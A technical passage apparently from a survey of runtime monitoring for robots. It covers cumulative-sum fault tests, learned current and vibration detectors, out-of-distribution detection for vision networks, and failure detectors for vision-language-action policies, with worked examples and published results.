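| 6 | 1.7 Nm | 1.2 | 5.7 (alarm) |

This comparison favors the cumulative sum because, with these settings, the sum raises more false alarms. On a healthy joint, a single reading exceeds 4 Nm about once in 32,000 readings, while the sum exceeds 5 about once in 900. Raising the sum's limit to 8.5 makes the false-alarm rates roughly equal. The sum then detects the fault after about nine readings, still far fewer than the 161 needed with the single-reading test.

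*Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) cites a proof by Lorden that, for independent readings, the cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case average delay of all tests with the same average time to a false alarm. But a robot model's errors aren't independent from one reading to the next. If cold grease adds a steady 0.7 Nm to a healthy joint's residual, the sum rises by 0.2 per reading on average and passes the alarm threshold of 8.5 after about 40 readings.

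### Learned detectors for current and vibration

Writing an accurate model of every motor and gearbox takes a lot of work. A learned anomaly detector replaces that model with one trained on recordings, often of healthy robots only. *FactoryNet* (2026) collected such recordings from industrial arms, including laboratory runs with 27 kinds of injected fault. It also tested a detector on an existing dataset from another arm. The detector's network was trained on 948 healthy runs to predict the torque in the arm's six joints from the commanded motion. The anomaly score for each of the 1,174 test runs was the network's average prediction error.

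The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random faulty run scores higher than a random healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. The AUROC depended heavily on what the network predicted.

| Predicted from the commanded motion | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Readings of the joints' torque sensors | 94.8% |
| Motor torque | 82.8% |
| Measured joint positions and speeds | 61.3% |

This is probably because an arm's controller compensates for many faults. If a joint becomes stiff, the controller applies more torque, so the movement looks almost normal. Extra data didn't necessarily help. A network that predicted motor torque from all 124 other signals reached only 76.2%.

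Performance also varied with the fault. The version that predicted motor torque reached 99.2% for wrongly timed motor currents and 95.8% for extra weight on the arm, but only 67.6% for collisions with cables. A brief snag barely changes the average error over a whole run. Because the score is available only at the end of a run, this detector could alert a technician but not stop the arm during a collision.

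Vibration can reveal damage that hardly affects a robot's movement. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (Khushivant, 2026) analysed 18 recorded flights of a six-rotor drone. The drone was healthy in six flights, had 5% damage to a propeller blade in another six, and had 10% damage in the rest. The software cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 1.3 s, measured how the vibration was spread across frequencies, and calculated whether a model of healthy flight or one of damaged flight explained the measurements better. It tested each flight using models trained only on the other 17.

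When the detector caught 80% of the windows with damage, it also raised false alarms in 20.4% of those without. Catching 95% increased the false-alarm rate to 69.4%. Khushivant considers 20.4% acceptable where missing a fault is worse than a false alarm. But a new window starts every 0.67 s, so a healthy drone would produce a false alarm about every three seconds on average. That is far too often if each alarm triggers a landing. Khushivant also claims detection rates of 81% for the smaller damage and 93% for the larger at a false-alarm rate of only 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the rates above.

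A majority vote over all the windows of a flight did much better, identifying all 12 damaged flights and misjudging one of the six healthy ones. However, the vote can't be completed until the drone has landed. A cumulative-sum test detected the damage during the flight, after an average of 21 s by Khushivant's calculation, but it also raised an alarm on every healthy flight.

Complete rotor failures are easier to detect. In *SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025), a simulated four-rotor drone lost all thrust from one rotor. Detection took 1.3 s on average, and the drone recovered in eight of ten runs. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) tested a real drone, in one case by hitting its propellers with a wooden stick. The blow jammed a motor only briefly but still triggered the motor-failure alarm, so such a monitor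 also needs a rule for when to treat the motor as working again.

Simulated results may be optimistic. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* cites a drone study whose software classified 93–99% of faults correctly in simulation but 85–88% in experiments. FactoryNet discarded 5,138 of its 37,500 simulated faults because they left no physical trace. Discarding them makes the labels reliable but removes some of the faults that are hardest to detect.

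### Temperature and slow wear

A rising motor temperature can mean a fault, a heavier load or a hot day. A monitor can predict the temperature from the load and surroundings and compare it with the measured temperature, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the motor ages. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) deals with this problem in motors outside robotics. One real overheating fault in the study led to catastrophic failure about two hours after it began. The study counted a change as harmless drift only if it lasted at least a day, and set a four-hour lag so that the monitor wouldn't learn to treat an overheating motor as normal.

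The same method could hide wear in a robot, because wear also lasts longer than a day. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior should therefore also have a fixed limit.

Forecasting handles wear more directly. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), on fleets of industrial robots, describes combining sensor data into a health indicator that changes steadily as a part degrades, then using it to predict the part's remaining useful life. For the warehouse base, the indicator could be its deceleration in a standard brake test. If that has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 m/s² in ten months, a linear forecast predicts that it will reach the envelope's value of 1.5 m/s² after another 15 months.

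Small measurement errors make such a forecast very uncertain. If each of the two readings could be wrong by 0.05 m/s², the brake might reach its limit in 8 months or in 35. Wear can also speed up, for instance if oil gets onto the lining. The forecast is good enough for ordering a new brake, but the robot still has to check its deceleration at every stop.

A robot could also use forecasts to spread wear more evenly across its motors. *RUL-Aware RRT* (2026) updates the estimated remaining life of each joint before planning a movement, then favours paths that put less load on the most worn motors.

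### Why healthy robots raise false alarms

Friction is a common source of error in fault detection. It varies with speed, load, temperature and age, and any error in the friction model appears as unexpected torque in a residual based on motor current. In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026), a momentum observer performed well in simulation, but its output on the real arm depended strongly on the arm's posture. Torque sensors placed after the gearbox reduce the problem because their readings exclude motor friction and most gear friction. Letting the arm warm up before a shift is a cheaper remedy, but it takes some working time.

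An unknown payload looks like a steady push. When Haddadin and colleagues attached a 2.4 kg mass to an arm without entering it in the controller, the observer calculated an outside force of about 23.5 N, the weight of the mass. A robot could weigh each box just after lifting it and subtract the result from later force estimates, but if a person's hand is resting on the box at that moment, the robot will subtract the hand's force as well.

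Contact can also be part of the task. Forces act on an arm when it presses a box into a full bin, and on a walking robot at every step. Raising the threshold during planned contact prevents false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive to a trapped hand.

Haddadin and colleagues suggest setting each joint's threshold by recording a range of contact-free movements, taking the joint's largest residual and adding a small margin. This keeps false alarms rare but can miss light contacts. They also propose a filter that passes only rapid changes in the residual. Most model errors change slowly, so filtering them out makes the monitor more sensitive to hard impacts. The filter also removes the signal from a slow squeeze, so the monitor must check the unfiltered residual as well.

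### When two sensors fail together

Comparing two measurements doesn't reveal an error they share, like the wrong tool length in the two-encoder example. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. Suppose the warehouse base has two distance sensors that send their readings through the same network switch. If a fault makes the switch repeat old messages from when the aisle was clear, both sensors still seem to report a clear aisle, and their agreement makes the reading look more trustworthy. If each sensor numbered its readings, the repeated numbers would expose the fault.

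Sensors that work on different principles share fewer weaknesses. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, but it wouldn't affect an ultrasonic sensor next to them. However, if all three sensors share a bracket, a collision that bends it would turn them all away from the aisle.

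## How does a robot detect inputs unlike its training data?

A robot's camera can work properly and still produce images unlike any in its network's training data. Two kinds of change produce these out-of-distribution (OOD) images. In covariate shift, the scene contains the usual things but looks different, for instance because of fog, blur or a new camera. In semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a dog in the aisle, or familiar things in a new arrangement, such as a shelf lying on its side.

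Fog changes how a box looks, but a robust network may still recognise it. A network that labels everything "box", "shelf" or "person", however, has no correct label for a dog. One change can cause both problems, as in Hodge and colleagues' example of a hospital robot that used to deal with staff and now deals with patients.

Some changes are sudden, like a lighting failure in a warehouse, and others are slow, like the growth of the plants around a farm robot. As with the worn bearing described earlier, a check on single readings can miss a small but lasting change. If dust on the lens gradually raises all of a detector's scores by half a standard deviation, the share of normal images above an alarm threshold of three standard deviations rises only from 0.13% to 0.62%. The average of 100 scores shows the shift clearly, provided the images are taken minutes apart rather than drawn from a few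 seconds of video.

One odd image may justify braking, while a lasting drift in the inputs probably means that developers have to retrain the network. Hodge and colleagues add that developers must then also revise the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough.

### From brightness to distances between features

The simplest detectors measure properties of the whole image. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied a network that keeps a taxiing drone aircraft on the centre line of a runway in a flight simulator. All its training images were from 9 a.m. It performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and the system effectively stopped working.

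Their monitor limits the brightness and fuzziness of the image and allows the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The time limit is probably the most useful rule, since a shadow on part of the runway may barely change the average brightness. The 2.30 p.m. cutoff may still be too late, because He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m.

They also simulated dirt on the lens. One network was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while a second network was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when dirt appears on one of those parts.

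Checking each measurement against its own limits can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose a detector measures the brightness of the floor and of the shelves, each in standard deviations from its average in the training images. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image of a brightly lit aisle, at (2, 2), fits this pattern, but an image of a bright floor between dark shelves, at (2, −2), does not, perhaps because water is reflecting the lamps. A range check that allows three standard deviations for each measurement accepts both images.

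The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

*d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*,

where *x* holds the image's features, *μ* their averages in training, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of *ρ*, this becomes

*d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)*.

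The bright aisle has a squared distance of (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, and the bright floor between dark shelves has one of (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80. If the training features follow a normal distribution, 99% of normal images have a squared distance below 9.2, so the detector would flag only the second image.

Real detectors usually take their features from an inner layer of the network, which may have hundreds. With 512 features, the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and estimating them takes many training images.

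Measuring distance from a single average can also miss unfamiliar inputs. If a robot works both in daylight and under lamps, its training features may form two clusters, with the overall average halfway between them. An input at that point would have a distance of zero, even though it resembles no training image. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest training examples, but the robot has to store the training features and search through them for every new image.

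### Reconstruction, confidence and disagreement

Another approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it only on normal images, hoping it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is called the reconstruction error.

The two brightness values can serve as a miniature image. The "autoencoder" compresses them into their average and uses that average as the rebuilt value for both.

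| Brightness of floor and shelves | Both within 3 standard deviations? | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | 4.2 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | yes | 80 | 8 |
| (10, 10) | no | 105 | 0 |

The last image is extremely bright, but its reconstruction is perfect because the two values still match. Checking the compressed number as well would help, since an average of 10 is far outside the training range. Real autoencoders become less accurate near the edge of the training data, and Hodge and colleagues describe the same remedy for them, which combines the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance of the compressed numbers.

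Some scores use only the network's output. A classifier first calculates a raw score *z* for each possible label and then converts these scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the highest probability. If the raw scores for "box" and "person" are 10 and 5 in one image and 2 and −3 in another, the confidence is 99.3% both times, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energy score also depends on their level:

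*E = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)*.

The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −2.0 for the second. Networks tend to produce higher raw scores, and so lower energy, for familiar images, which makes the second image more suspicious. Energy is not always the better score, however. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several output scores in which none was best on every dataset and network, but plain confidence did best overall.

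An ensemble is several networks trained separately for the same task. If five networks place the edge of a box at 41, 42, 41, 43 and 42 cm, the robot can be more confident than if they place it at 35, 48, 41, 52 and 39 cm. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. They can also give the same wrong answer, especially if they were trained on the same images. Hodge and colleagues consider the uncertainty estimates from ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

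### Detectors that judge meaning

A scene can be dangerous even if the network interprets every object in it correctly. A drone may locate its landing pad precisely while the pad is covered in burning debris. An automated car may correctly recognise traffic lights that are lying on the back of a truck.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for inputs unlike a robot's training data, with a fast stage and a slow stage.

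1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, such as which objects are on the landing pad and which are on the ground.
2. A small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The fast stage compares this embedding with stored ones from normal operation. If even the most similar ones differ too much, it raises an alarm.
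4. A larger language model then decides whether the robot should continue or use one of its prepared fallbacks. Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach all the fallbacks that were available at the alarm.

The last step is necessary because the two stages differ so much in speed. On the drone's computer, the object detector and the small language model together took 53 ms per image. An answer over the internet took an average of 3.1 s from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 s from GPT-4. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers about 8 m while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 m while waiting for GPT-4, so it usually has to slow down to keep its fallbacks within reach.

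In a simulation of 500 scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area the language model had chosen. It did so in 23% of cases with an earlier method that ignored the model's response delay, and in 15% when it began planning a fallback only after detecting the danger. These figures don't measure how well the language model chose. The team also assumed the model would answer within 1.5 s, half the average they measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

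The team then tested a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, the test drone went to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the fast stage, but the language model correctly let the landing continue.

A separate test measured the language models' judgement on written descriptions of anomalies an air taxi might meet. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the real drone used because it was faster, the figures were 82% and 28%. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate, but a robot designer would still have to measure the longest delay, not just the average.

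The fast stage can also trigger the slow one too often. In the tests with written scenarios, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the normal observations exceeded it. At ten checks a second, that would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, and both GPT models took longer than that to process one.

They also compared detectors on simulated driving scenes modelled on known failures of automated cars.

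| Detector | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings from Mistral, a larger language model | 95% | 5% |
| Text embeddings from MPNet, the small model on the drone | 69% | 5% |
| Image embeddings from CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, with no stored images from the test routes | 99% | 57% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |

The text embeddings had an advantage here because the descriptions came from the simulator's own list of objects and so contained no recognition errors. CLIP, which turns images directly into embeddings, worked well when the stored images included the same streets. On new streets it flagged more than half of the normal scenes, because its embeddings mix appearance with content. A text description leaves out details of appearance such as the colour of the houses, but also anything the object detector misses.

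*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) later applied the fast stage to a robotic crane, using the movements of its joints instead of camera images. The language model's embeddings of the raw numbers were too similar to tell different movements apart, so the researchers translated each speed into one of five phrases, from "very slow" to "very fast". This makes movements easier to distinguish but hides any change of speed within a category.

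*Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) adds a memory. After a disturbance, a slow vision-language model infers the likely cause, and the robot stores an embedding of it. The robot can then search its camera images quickly to detect the same cause before reaching it, but it must have encountered that kind of disturbance once already. Hodge and colleagues also mention FORTRESS, a follow-up that generates new fallbacks during operation instead of choosing from a prepared list. FORTRESS treats a fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure, a test that is less reassuring in new situations.

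*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) leaves out the separate object detector. It gives several recent video frames to a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, which must answer "Normal" or "Anomaly". An anomaly is a violation of conditions written in the prompt, not a statistically rare scene. This lets engineers specify what matters for the task, but the prompt, like a written ODD, covers only what somebody thought of. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that the model needs information about what the particular vehicle can and can't do.

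### Do unfamiliar inputs predict errors?

A robot's designer cares about unfamiliar images mainly because the network may misinterpret them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should therefore judge monitors by how well they detect errors, not by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. (Inputs that cause errors are the out-of-model-scope, or OMS, inputs defined earlier.)

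One of their arguments is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. An image can be brightened in small steps, and no single step makes it OOD. It is much clearer whether the network's answer is correct, at least for test images with known labels.

They also point out that a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, as in the earlier examples of boxes. Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore miss some errors. To measure how many, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector. They paired each of three collections of small photographs with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three were manipulated to mislead the network. Running two networks on each pairing gave 54 tests. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could reject every unfamiliar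 image and accept every familiar one.

In at least half of the 18 tests with new objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. New objects should be the easiest case for such a detector, because the network has no correct label for them and every answer it gives is an error. The detector missed more of the network's errors in the tests with altered and manipulated images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

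An OOD detector could miss a far larger share of errors on a robot than in these tests, because unfamiliar objects are rarer there. If a network mislabels 5% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%, in a test with 10,000 images of each kind. If only one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, 10,000 images contain 10 errors on unfamiliar objects and about 500 on familiar ones, so the same detector catches 2% of the errors.

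Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to detect unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether a network's features stay within the ranges observed in training, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. A developer who wants to catch errors might therefore pick the wrong detector by relying on published out-of-distribution (OOD) results.

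They also improved this detector slightly by leaving out the training images that the network misclassified. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to have unusual features that widened the accepted ranges. Without such images, the average share of errors caught across the 54 tests rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless rejections. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same error-based definition of a good monitor.

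All these experiments used image classifiers, not robots, but the central argument applies equally to a warehouse robot that misjudges where the edge of an ordinary box is.

Unfamiliar inputs still call for caution because the safety case covers only the intended operating domain, as Hodge and colleagues point out, though they agree that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe. Correctly locating one box in orange film is little evidence of how often a network would be right about the next hundred. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test images strongly, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all these images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one, but few people would want to work near a robot that is wrong one time in five.

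This argument is weaker when the unfamiliar feature has nothing to do with the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but many detectors would report high uncertainty. A sensible compromise might be for the robot to slow down when an image is unfamiliar and save it for developers to examine, and to stop when there are also signs of an error.

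*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) looks for such signs inside the network. It identifies the internal features a landing network normally uses to estimate its position. If those features are missing for a new image, the monitor discards the estimate, even when the image looks ordinary and the network's confidence seems high. This could catch errors that an OOD detector misses, though the estimate can still be wrong when those features are present.

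### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar input

Even a detector with unlimited training data can't catch every possible change. Any detector that examines one image at a time and raises false alarms on 5% of normal images will miss a change in the surroundings that leaves only the other 95%. The mix of images then differs from the training data, but the detector never raises an alarm, so it does worse than raising alarms at random on 5% of images.

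The proof assumes that the detector examines each image separately and that any change in the mix of images counts as unfamiliar, even if each image could have come from the training data. A detector that examines batches could notice this particular change, because there is only a 0.6% chance that 100 independent normal images trigger no alarm. But the same proof applies to batches, since a batch detector raises no alarm if it receives only batches it accepts.

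A stricter definition would count an image as unfamiliar only if it never occurs in normal operation. A detector built from a complete set of normal images could then be perfect, but developers have only a limited sample. Suppose boxes in orange film appear in one in 20,000 normal images in one warehouse and never appear in another. A random set of 10,000 training images from the first warehouse has a 61% chance of containing no orange film, in which case it could equally have come from the second. A detector built from such a set must treat orange film the same way in both warehouses, so it is wrong in one of them.

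Developers also cannot define familiar images as those that lie between training images. Guérin and colleagues cite research showing that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images, because images have so many dimensions.

Detectors can still work in practice because some changes are more likely or more dangerous than others. Each detector relies on an assumption about which changes will occur, such as that dangerous images will have features far from those of the training images. Its developers should therefore specify which changes it is meant to detect, such as fog or unknown objects, and a good result on fog is not evidence that it can detect unknown objects.

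### The state of practice

Hodge and colleagues reviewed out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for safety assurance in October 2025 and found many methods but little evidence that would satisfy a safety engineer. Most algorithms had been tested only on small or medium-sized datasets. Very few papers reported a detector's running time, and even fewer gave the maximum, which engineers need to calculate a moving robot's stopping distance.

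Some studies have been criticised for treating "in-distribution" as another word for "safe". Most research examines how unusual data affect the network, not what the robot then does. Mislabelling a distant box may have no consequences, but mislabelling one in front of the gripper could lead the robot to break something.

The published methods also don't fit every robot. A warehouse robot, for example, needs a box's location at least as much as its label. Dario and colleagues note that most detectors were designed for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and that very few exist for networks that also locate objects.

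New objects that closely resemble the training data remain difficult to detect. A detector sensitive enough to notice a slightly different kind of box may also react to noise or a small change in lighting, while one that ignores such changes may miss the new box. Large pretrained models also make detectors harder to test, because the models may have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar images.

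Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a required detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for a detector, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". When a detector reveals a kind of input that the training data barely cover, engineers currently tend to restrict what the network may do or where it may operate. In the warehouse, that could mean keeping boxes in orange film out of the aisles until somebody has collected enough pictures of them.

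## How are failures of learned robot policies detected during a task?

A learned policy can fail even when every motor and sensor works and nothing unusual is in view. Developers train VLA policies largely on recordings of people steering a robot. If the warehouse robot's gripper is 2 mm too far left, the next camera image differs slightly from the recordings, so the next movement may be slightly worse. If the error grows by 20% with every new plan, it reaches about 12 mm after ten plans, and the gripper closes beside the box even though each image along the way showed an ordinary arm and shelf.

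In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected simulated runs of three VLA policies and found that each tended to fail differently. The policy π0 mostly repeated a grasp that had already missed. Its variant π0-FAST made large arm movements that achieved nothing, while OpenVLA often stopped moving. A policy can also move smoothly while doing the wrong thing, such as fetching the blue box when told to fetch the red one.

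Monitors check a learned policy's plans, its internal features or the camera images for signs of failure. Some also predict where a planned movement will lead.

### Disagreement between successive plans

VLA policies commonly plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, then plan again. In the FailureSpot experiments, π0 planned 50 actions and carried out 5, so the other 45 overlapped with the next plan. The two plans mostly agree on the overlapping actions while a task goes well, but often diverge when it goes wrong.

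Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure the disagreement with a score called action chunk consistency (ACC). For one direction of movement, the raw score is

*average of |old position − new position| / range of the new plan*,

where the range is the distance between the lowest and highest positions in the overlapping part of the new plan. The monitor averages this score over the three directions of space. The following plans are invented.

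| Old plan (cm) | New plan (cm) | Average difference | Range | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 16 | 10, 12, 15, 17 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 10, 12, 14, 16 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 10, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Because of the division, a tiny reversal during slow, precise work counts as much as a large one during a fast movement. A policy sometimes changes its plan for a good reason, so the monitor also smooths the score, giving the previous smoothed score a weight of 90% and the new raw score 10%. If the raw score jumped from 0.07 to 1.0 and stayed there, the smoothed score would cross a threshold of 0.5 only at the sixth new plan, a delay of about three seconds at two plans a second.

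Sentinel, described in Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses STAC, an earlier consistency check that needs more computation. STAC samples many possible plans at each step and compares their spread with the spread one step earlier, which allows for policies with several good options, such as reaching round a bottle from either side. But once the arm starts round the left side, plans for the right side disappear from the samples, and the spread changes although nothing has gone wrong. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that STAC raises false alarms at such moments. Their own score compares each new plan only with the one the arm was following, and it did better than STAC on nearly all their real tasks.

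In simulation, the result depended on the policy. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, STAC averaged 1.00 and ACC 0.96 for the policy X-VLA. For π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, STAC averaged only 0.45 and ACC 0.75. STAC is also slow. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports 224 ms per check with 32 sampled plans, compared with 67 ms for π0.5 on its own.

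Consistency checks miss failures in which successive plans agree. Ma and colleagues trained a detector only on labels calculated from the disagreement between plans and the size of the planned movements. The detector scored a random failed run higher than a random successful one in 76% of cases for π0-FAST but only 36% for π0, which is worse than guessing. This fits how the two policies fail, since π0 repeats a grasp with much the same plan each time, while π0-FAST swings the arm and its plans vary more.

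Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. Neither part needs recordings of failures.

### Novelty scores learned from successful runs

FAIL-Detect and FIPER measure how much the current situation differs from successful runs, so they also work without recorded failures. Both start from features that a network extracts from the robot's observations.

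FAIL-Detect's best score, LogpZO, uses a network trained to map the features of successful runs to points clustered around zero. The monitor treats a new observation as unlikely if the network maps it far from zero. FIPER uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. The second network's error tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. FIPER combines this error with a measure of how widely the policy's sampled plans scatter, and combining the two makes FIPER about as slow as STAC.

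VLA-FAIL also scores novelty. For each action in the plan, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's current internal features and those for its training data, then takes the largest distance as the score. Policies such as π0.5 start every plan from random numbers, so the same image can produce different features. The monitor avoids this by using the same random numbers for every check.

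The complete VLA-FAIL monitor raises an alarm if either the novelty score or ACC crosses its threshold. It added 1 ms to π0.5's planning time of 77 ms and 3 ms to X-VLA's 136 ms. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy. With π0.5 on a task with blocks, ACC alone scored 0.95, the novelty score 0.73 and the combination 0.81. On a task with cups, the combination scored 0.63 and its two parts 0.60 and 0.58. Combining the scores therefore protects against picking the wrong one for a task, but the monitor also raises a false alarm whenever either score does.

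Novelty scores can work well on some tasks and badly on others. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that a monitor detects and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. Guessing gives 50%. On a real robot, LogpZO reached 89% for stacking plates but only 65% for folding cloth and 63% for picking up cubes. Cloth may be difficult because it folds into a new shape each time, so even a successful run can look unfamiliar. A failure is also likely to go undetected when a gripper repeatedly misses a cube, because each attempt resembles the start of a normal grasp.

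### Probes on the policy's internal features

SAFE is a small network that turns a VLA policy's internal features into a failure score before the robot carries out the action they produce. It learns from successful and failed runs. Liu and colleagues found that SAFE did not measurably increase computing time, because the policy already calculates the features.

The original training method labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. If the warehouse robot works normally for the first 45 seconds of a one-minute run and then drops the box, three quarters of these labels are wrong. To correct this, FailureSpot first trains the detector on the labels calculated from the plans. People then mark when the failure began in the runs where the detector's predictions are least certain. They had to label only about 15% of the runs.

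On seven simulated tasks absent from its training data, FailureSpot ranked a random moment of failure above a random normal moment in 90.5% of cases for π0, compared with 76.6% for the better version of SAFE. For OpenVLA, FailureSpot was no better than SAFE (66.5% and 67.7%). Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker results for OpenVLA to its planning only one action at a time, which leaves no overlap between successive plans to compare.

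*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, by Park, Li and colleagues (2026), trains a failure detector without labels for individual moments. During training, the detector's highest score in each failed run has to exceed its highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The detector therefore learns to score harmless oddities, such as a brief hesitation in a successful run, lower than failures. The method then finds the steepest rise in the failed run's scores, treats it as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

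Park and colleagues tested the method on a real arm controlled by π0.5. The table shows balanced accuracy for tasks in the detector's training data and tasks left out of it.

| Monitor | Cubes, included | Cubes, left out | Kitchen, included | Kitchen, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | 69.9% | 66.0% | 89.5% | 83.7% |
| SAFE | 99.2% | 79.7% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 96.6% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

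SAFE's near-perfect result on the included cube tasks was a poor guide to its performance on the ones left out. But in the kitchen it did better on the tasks left out, so task difficulty probably matters as much as whether the detector has encountered the task. Because the tasks left out used the same arm and policy, they don't show how a detector would perform on a different robot.

A probe also can't recover information that the policy never extracted from the images. When Liu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's features in two dimensions, successful and failed runs largely overlapped, though some of the difference may lie in the dimensions that the plot leaves out.

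### Judging progress and predicting outcomes

A monitor can also use video of the task instead of data from the policy. Park and colleagues tried this by showing a general vision-language model the video so far and asking it at each step whether the robot was failing. The model took 2.3 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, while their own detector took a millisecond and reached 84%. They applied a strict rule to the model, flagging a run as failed after a single "failure" answer. Under this rule, a model that wrongly answers "failure" on 1% of frames, with independent errors, would flag 63% of successful 100-frame runs.

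Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, specialised a smaller vision-language model for monitoring. It receives the task instruction and eight successive sets of camera images, and outputs three things:

- the current phase of the task, such as picking, handing over or placing
- the probability that the robot is failing
- the probability that the task is complete.

RoboMonitor first learns to predict features of later images from earlier images and the robot's commands, using 25 hours of unlabelled recordings that cover 12 tasks and two kinds of robot. It then learns the three outputs from a much smaller set of labelled runs. With 52 labelled runs, it recognised the task phase correctly 93% of the time, but its failure detection was weak. Its average precision was 46% (100% would be perfect), while a competing model reached 59% with the same labels. With 100 labelled runs,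 RoboMonitor's average precision rose to 72% and overtook the competing model's. A model can apparently learn the phases of a task from recordings of normal work, but it still needs enough labelled examples of failures to detect them well.

Ajith and colleagues then connected the monitor to software that starts a prepared recovery when the monitor detects a failure. They ran 40 trials in simulation, where two arms sorted tools, and 40 on a real pair of arms that packed reels into a tote.

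| | Simulated sorting | Real packing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 | 13 |
| Trials completed | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

In the real trials, five failures went unrecovered and five trials remained incomplete, so most missed failures or unsuccessful recoveries probably left the trial incomplete. The monitor never triggered a needless recovery, which is encouraging, but a monitor that did so in 7% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of triggering none in 40 trials. On a line that packs 500 reels a shift, a 7% rate would mean 35 needless recoveries per shift.

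Each check took 180 to 200 ms on a workstation graphics processor. That is fast enough to notice a dropped reel and pick it up again, but slow for preventing a collision, since a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels up to 10 cm in that time.

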